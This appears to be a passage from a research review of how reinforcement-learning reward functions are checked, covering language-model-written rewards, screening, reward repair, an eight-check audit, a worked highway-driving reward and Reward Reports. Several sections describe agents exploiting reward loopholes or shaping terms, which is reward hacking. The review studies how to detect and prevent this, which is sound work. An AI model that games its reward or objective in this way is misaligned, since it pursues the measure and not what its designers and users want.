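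Even when a reference reward is available, a short distance from it may be a poor predictor of how well the trained policy performs. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* used EPIC to track the rewards that four automated systems wrote over five rounds of revision. On the robot-arm tasks of Meta-World, the best rewards were 0.2 to 0.3 from the reference reward, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. Revision did not generally reduce the distance, which fell significantly in one of 40 combinations of system and task and rose in ten. Closeness also did not predict which rewards trained better policies. The rank correlation between distance and benchmark score was −0.08 on Meta-World and +0.08 on a second set of tasks.

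The result also depends on which steps are compared. The team sampled 1,024 steps from the behaviour of a competent policy, which never flails, so two reward functions could agree on every sampled step and still differ completely in the reward they give for flailing. The reference may also be wrong, as with the backward-hopping humanoid.

### Screening rewards that a language model wrote

Quick checks are more valuable when reward design is automated, because a language model can write candidate reward functions much faster than a computer can train policies on them. Some systems therefore screen each candidate before training. CARD, a system by Sun and colleagues (2025), stores trajectories from earlier rounds and checks whether a new reward function scores the successful ones above the failed ones. If the function fails this check, CARD sends it back without training a policy on it. This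 is the preference test with recorded success in place of human judgement. A system for Gran Turismo similarly trains policies only on the candidates most consistent with preferences collected earlier.

There is little evidence on whether such screening helps. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* rebuilds CARD and other systems from interchangeable parts in a common framework, BIRD. CARD used about a tenth as many training steps as the other systems and performed worse, though by less than the difference in computing would suggest. But CARD also trains one candidate per round while the others train eight, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of screening. Outside Meta-World, the rebuilt CARD had no success signal, and its screen passed every candidate.

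BIRD's main experiment switched 30 design choices on, one at a time, in up to three systems and on nine tasks. Four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of the policy that earned the most from the candidate reward during training, instead of the last version
- giving the language model a summary of the results
- ranking candidates by success at the task
- showing the language model the previous four turns of its work

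The 30 concerned how to generate rewards, train policies, evaluate them and select winners. None was a way to screen rewards before training, so the result is not evidence against CARD's check, although a reader could easily take it that way.

In a separate search for a better system, the team tried a screen that checked, before training, whether a candidate reward scored a scripted expert higher than a policy that acts at random. It rejected none of the roughly 600 candidates. Removing the screen made no difference in one comparison. When the team later removed it permanently, the new system's lead in task success over the system it started from fell from 0.13 to 0.01, although the uncertainty intervals overlap. Because the screen had rejected nothing, the loss of filtering can't explain any real drop. One possible cause is that the language model no longer received each candidate's score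 for the expert.

The lack of rejections more likely means that the check was too easy than that language models now write rewards good enough to make it unnecessary. A robot arm that moves at random rarely gets near the object, so almost any reward for approaching the object will favour the expert. The crash halfway to the destination is a harder test because the car collects a lot of reward before it fails. A screen needs failures of that kind, which a person or a tool has to find.

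### Searching for the revealing case

Engineers usually discover that a self-driving car's reward function is flawed when the car meets an unusual road and drives badly, and they then revise the reward's weights. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) presents a program that tries to find such roads before the car is deployed.

It treats the designer's weights as a clue to what she wants, not as a definition of it. If she has tested her reward function on three roads, all that is known is that it produces good behaviour on those three, and many other sets of weights would do so too. The program keeps a sample of such sets, each with a probability. It assumes that a designer is more likely to write weights w when the behaviour they produce earns a high return under the reward she truly wants, with a probability proportional to

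exp(β × true return of the behaviour that w produces)

where β expresses how careful she is. For each candidate road, the program then estimates how much her answer would reduce its uncertainty:

gain = uncertainty now − expected uncertainty after she designs a reward for that road

It shows her the road with the largest gain. Different plausible weights tend to produce different driving on that road, so her current weights have a good chance of being wrong there. She revises them, and the cycle repeats.

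In the test task, a car had to merge into the leftmost lane among other vehicles and traffic cones, and its reward had six weighted features. He and Dragan first simulated the designer so they knew the true weights. Their method recovered good weights faster than picking roads at random or picking the most crowded ones. Some of the useful roads looked easy, including one with only two other vehicles, where the car crashed.

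They then recruited 14 robotics experts from their university, who designed rewards over four rounds with each way of choosing roads. Nobody knew the true weights this time, so the researchers counted violations of seven criteria, including collisions, leaving the road and stopping. Rewards designed with the program's roads led to the fewest violations on roads outside the design set. The experts also judged that the program's roads exposed worse driving than the crowded ones did. In several of the cases they rated worst, the car narrowly missed another vehicle but violated none of the seven criteria, so a search for violations alone would not have found these cases.

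The method requires a lot of computation because the program must plan the best drive for every sampled set of weights on every candidate road. This was feasible with simple simulated cars, but He and Dragan leave open how to do it efficiently when each plan requires a reinforcement learning run. The search looks for roads on which different weights favor different drives. If none of the six features measures an outcome, no set of weights can reward or penalize it directly, so the search cannot test how it should be valued. The designer can add a feature for that outcome, but she has to notice that it is missing.

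*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a later method that trains a policy on the designer's reward and asks a person to compare its trajectories with those of a reference policy, such as a simple rule-based controller. Where the person's preferences conflict with the reward, the method learns a correction to add to the reward, favouring corrections that lower the worse trajectory's score over those that raise the better one's. It then trains again on the corrected reward. This resembles the loophole check, except that an optimiser supplies the bad trajectory. On a set of benchmarks known for such loopholes, the corrected rewards led to better policies than rewards learned entirely from preferences, and needed fewer comparisons.

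### The trajectories and the preferences

All these tools are limited by the cases they are given. In the developers' tests of the coefficient, scores from 12 trajectories ordered 54 reward functions much as scores from 1,200 did, with an average rank correlation of 0.83, or 0.93 with 25 trajectories. But all the trajectories came from partly trained agents in a single layout, with food and water in adjacent corners. Booth and colleagues had found far more rewards valid in that kind of layout than in the hardest one. More trajectories from the easy layout would make the score steadier but would not reveal this difference.

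Even a varied sample can miss a rare loophole. If one trajectory in a hundred exploits a loophole, a set of 12 has only an 11 per cent chance of including one. A larger set is more likely to include one, but a single loophole then has little effect on the coefficient. Suppose 100 trajectories include one that people would put last and the reward function puts first, while it ranks the other 99 perfectly. Of the 4,950 pairs, 99 are reversed, and the coefficient is 0.96. A strong optimiser would still produce the loophole every time. A designer should therefore look at which pairs are reversed before looking at the score, as the plot in the first user study allowed people to do.

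The preferences can also be wrong. Muslimani and colleagues prove that random mistakes do not change which reward function scores highest under Soft-TAC if each label is more likely right than wrong, some available reward function fits all the correct labels, and α is infinitely large. Their experiments used an α of 1. The proof also does not cover a person who makes the same mistake every time.

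When both Lunar Lander clips showed a failure, the labeller sometimes preferred a lander that crashed quickly to one that hovered first, because a quick crash saves fuel. That is reasonable if the crash is inevitable, but a reward function cannot distinguish inevitable crashes from avoidable ones. To match those labels, it has to score a fast crash above a slow one, so an agent that has not yet learned to land may learn to crash sooner.

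## How widely the checks are used

A paper can cite the audit, report the details recommended in it, or run the checks. Citations are easy to find, but nobody seems to have systematically counted the papers that run the checks. There is also no obvious example of a designer running all eight on a new reward function and publishing what changed as a result. The closest figure to a count is from the survey by Booth and colleagues, in which 2 of 24 practitioners had scored example trajectories to evaluate their latest reward.

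Designers may still use the checks without reporting them. A designer who finds that a reward function ranks a crash above staying parked, and raises the collision penalty to fix it, has little reason to mention this in a paper. Any reader who does the arithmetic can find the failures that remain in a published reward function, but may have no way to know which ones were fixed before publication.

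### What citing papers take from the audit

Several later works cite the audit as evidence of a problem and then offer their own solution. Han, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Generating and Evolving Reward Functions for Highway Driving with Large Language Models*, cite it for the claim that designers rely on tedious trial and error, and use a language model to revise reward functions instead. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite it for a similar claim and propose learning corrections from people's preferences. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, identify redundant terms and mismatched preferences as further problems and propose a new design process. These works cite the audit without applying its checks, but they are not a representative sample.

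Shi and Knox cite two 2023 papers, the audit and the study by Booth and colleagues, to support their statement that experts commonly work by trial and error. The figures in those papers (all eight driving teams that replied, and 92 per cent of surveyed practitioners) cover rewards that people designed before most of them could have read the audit, so they cannot show whether the audit changed how people design rewards.

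### One highway reward, checked

The work by Han and colleagues illustrates the gap between citing the audit and running the checks. Their language model writes reward functions for highway-env, the driving simulator, and revises them after seeing how the trained agents perform. They print one of these revisions as code. At each step, it appears to calculate

r = 0.6 × collision + 0.2 × speed + 0.2 × lane

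The collision term is 1 until the car crashes and almost 0 afterwards. The speed term is 1 at a good speed and close to 0 when the car is very slow, and the lane term is 1 in the right-hand lane. Han and colleagues test their agents over 40 steps. The table gives newly calculated undiscounted returns over those 40 steps, assuming a crash ends the episode.

| Drive | Return |
|---|---|
| Keeps right at a good speed for all 40 steps | 40 |
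| Crawls along the right-hand lane for all 40 steps | 32 |
| Drives well, then crashes on step 20 | 19.4 |
| Drives well, then crashes on step 40 | 39.4 |

The function ranks a crash halfway below a slow, safe drive, so it passes a version of the test that most of the audited functions failed. The car earns reward for every step without a crash, so it loses the remaining reward if it crashes early. But the function still tolerates a very high risk of crashing. Fast driving scores higher than crawling unless the car crashes halfway on more than about 39 per cent of its drives, because the two score equally at a success rate of (32 − 19.4)/(40 − 19.4), or about 0.61. A crash on the last step lowers the score by only 0.6 points, as much as three steps of crawling.

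The size of the problem depends on the discount factor γ and on whether the 40-step limit counts as a real ending, and Han and colleagues report neither. They use the simulator's standard training setup, so a reader could look for γ there. If the limit is only an interruption, a crash loses the car 0.6 points plus all the later reward it would have earned. At 1 point per step, that later reward is worth γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 points at a γ of 0.99 but 4 at 0.8.

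Han and colleagues report that the new rewards led to a success rate 22 per cent higher on average than the simulator's hand-written reward. They define success as 40 steps without a collision, so a car that drove slowly throughout could still succeed, although the task description also includes high speed. The result is evidence of fewer crashes, but without the cars' speeds it does not show that the new rewards represent the whole task better.

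*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) also covers rewards that a language model wrote, and informally sorts 200 of them into popular categories, including progress, collision avoidance and clean overtaking. One category, labelled as following the optimal path, rewards the car for staying near the centre line. Jaritz and colleagues had reported in 2018 that such a term kept their rally car off the racing line. The label suggests that the language model, like human designers before it, treated staying near the centre line as a goal rather than a means.

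*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) similarly classifies reward terms, by purpose and by whether they are dense or sparse, to help researchers choose terms for their own tasks. One listed term gives a small bonus for every step without a collision. A parked car would also receive this bonus, which helps with the crash comparison but also encourages staying parked. Whether the bonus is a good idea depends on the other terms, so a designer who picks terms from a catalogue still has to check their sum.

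### Which checks are hard to apply

Abouelazm and colleagues reviewed the driving literature in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* and found no comprehensive framework for validating a reward function other than the eight checks. Their criticism that the checks are hard to evaluate is fair for the loopholes check but much less so for most of the others.

| Check | Work for the designer | When it is finished |
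|---|---|---|
| Mismatched preference orderings | Calculate two returns | After one reversed pair; a correct pair settles little |
| Undesired risk tolerance | Calculate a third return and solve one equation | Once people agree on an acceptable risk |
| Incomplete problem specification | Write down the reward, discount factor, time step and termination rules | When all four are on the page |
| Trial-and-error reward design | Recall or record why each change was made | When every change has a reason |
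| Redundant attributes | Compare each pair of terms (ten pairs for five terms) | After the last pair |
| Unsafe reward shaping | Mark terms that reward a means, and justify them | When each has a proof or a persuasive argument |
| Missing attributes | List the outcomes people care about | Never with certainty |
| Learnable loopholes | Edit a bad trajectory and compare returns | Quickly for a suspected loophole, never for all of them |

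The complaint that the checks are difficult applies more to auditing other people's reward functions than to checking one's own. A designer can compare the rewards for a crash and a parked car in minutes, while an outsider may first have to track down missing details. The open-ended checks are useful even when incomplete, since one missing outcome or confirmed loophole is enough reason to revise a function.

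Abouelazm and colleagues want an automatic framework instead, and suggest starting with programs that generate critical traffic scenarios. These programs create or alter situations to see whether an agent has an accident. They would help find trajectories worth checking, but a person or program would still have to calculate whether the reward function scored the accident above a safe alternative. Automated ranking measures can make that comparison once they have suitable trajectories and preferences.

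### Reward Reports

One proposal would make the reasons behind a reward function part of its routine documentation. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022), in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, argue that the main risks of conventional machine learning lie in a model's outputs, while those of reinforcement learning come from how designers specify the task. They therefore want designers to document the specification in a Reward Report, which records:

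- the types of feedback the system uses
- the performance metrics that the designers considered
- why they thought the chosen states, actions and rewards were appropriate
- the conditions under which they will update the report

The white paper recommends such reports for external oversight of algorithms in safety-critical fields. It names regulators, standards agencies and civil society organisations as the intended readers, and says third parties should be able to audit the design choices and challenge them in court.

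In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) develop the format and extend it to systems that developers retrain after release, even if the systems do not formally use reinforcement learning. They argue that a series of model cards, an existing form of documentation for trained models, would not be enough because it would not record why the designers chose a learning algorithm, what they expected of it, or what evidence would change their minds. A Reward Report is meant to gain new entries as the system and its effects change.

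Such a record would help with some of the checks by giving an auditor the designer's reasons for changing the reward and a list of outcomes to compare with the reward's terms. But a designer could document every choice honestly and still publish a function that ranks crashing above staying parked. The report would have to include a few calculated returns to show this.

There is little evidence that developers have adopted reward reports, and there seems to be no count of how many have. "Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning" includes example reports on Meta's BlenderBot 3 chatbot, DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero, the film recommender MovieLens and the traffic-control project Flow. These show that the format can cover very different systems, but not that developers use it. Gilbert and colleagues also set up a public repository for contributions.

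### Guidance for designers

Much of the practical guidance comes from people connected with the audit. Knox and James MacGlashan presented *How to Specify Reinforcement Learning Objectives* at a workshop in 2024. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites both that paper and the audit. The citations are evidence that researchers read this work, but not that they apply it.

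In his lecture slides on specifying aligned problems, Knox states that there are no best practices yet and sketches some. The designer starts with the smallest set of outcomes that distinguishes success from failure. For each outcome, the designer finds a per-step reward that adds up to it over a whole trajectory. For example, −1 per step adds up to minus the time taken. The designer then combines these rewards in a weighted sum. The preference check happens during design, as the designer adjusts the weights until the function ranks outcomes and gambles as people would. Finally, the designer evaluates the result.

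Knox also recommends choosing rewards whose totals have a plain meaning. If a game gives a reward of 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, the expected return is the probability of winning, and anyone can judge whether that is the right objective. He suggests that designers who keep shaping in a separate function plot the shaped return beside the true return during training. If the shaped return rises while the true return falls, the agent is exploiting the shaping.

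The slides also warn that some algorithms clip rewards, meaning they cut off values outside a fixed range. The eight checks do not cover this explicitly. If a designer gives −1,000,000 for a collision and 1 for reaching the goal, clipping to between −1 and 1 makes the penalty and the reward equal in size. An auditor who used the printed numbers would approve a collision penalty that the agent never received.

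Shi and Knox turn similar advice into a more formal procedure. The designer first asks why each objective matters until only fundamental ones remain, so that avoiding traffic becomes minimising time. The designer then finds something measurable to represent each fundamental objective. To avoid counting anything twice, the designer next draws a diagram of which measurements cause which others and selects the set that is easiest to measure and accounts for them all. Finally, the designer sets the weights by asking a person to choose between invented outcomes. For instance, someone who prefers a 20-minute trip costing $8 to a 30-minute trip costing $5 values a minute at more than 30 cents. Each answer rules out some possible weights, and the procedure picks questions that narrow them down quickly.

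These steps address missing attributes, redundancy and mismatched preferences in turn, but the selection step could bring back unsafe shaping. An outcome counts as covered if the chosen measurements cover all its direct causes. If the diagram lists speed and following distance as the only causes of collisions, the designer can reward those two and leave collisions out, which would reward a means of safe driving instead of the result. The procedure also treats every answer as final, so one mistaken choice can permanently exclude the right weights. Shi and Knox limit the paper to process and theory, and do not test whether designers who follow the procedure write better rewards.

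### Why designers may skip the checks

The sources more often explain why researchers neglect reward design in general than why they don't use these checks. In *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Roy (2024) points out that most research reports results on established benchmarks, which already have rewards, so many researchers never have to specify one. He adds, citing the audit, that the reward becomes a major factor in success or failure when someone builds a system for a real application. Abouelazm and colleagues say that researchers working on driving pay too little attention to the design phase. They also object to the manual work that the checks require.

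Other explanations are conjectural. Knox speculates that authors who leave out parts of the problem specification do not see reward design as a critical part of their project. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conjecture that trial and error can eventually produce usable rewards, though slowly and only with expertise that many people lack. If they are right, experienced designers may feel little need for another method.

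Incentives may also affect how widely the checks are used, although none of these works measures their effect. Reviewers can easily compare two success rates, while a reversed preference ordering gives them a reason to doubt the whole experiment. A researcher who inherits a faulty benchmark reward also has a reason to leave it alone, because correcting it would make new returns incomparable with earlier ones. Reporting results under both the inherited and corrected rewards would preserve the comparison, but would require extra training if the researcher also wants an agent that learns from the corrected one.
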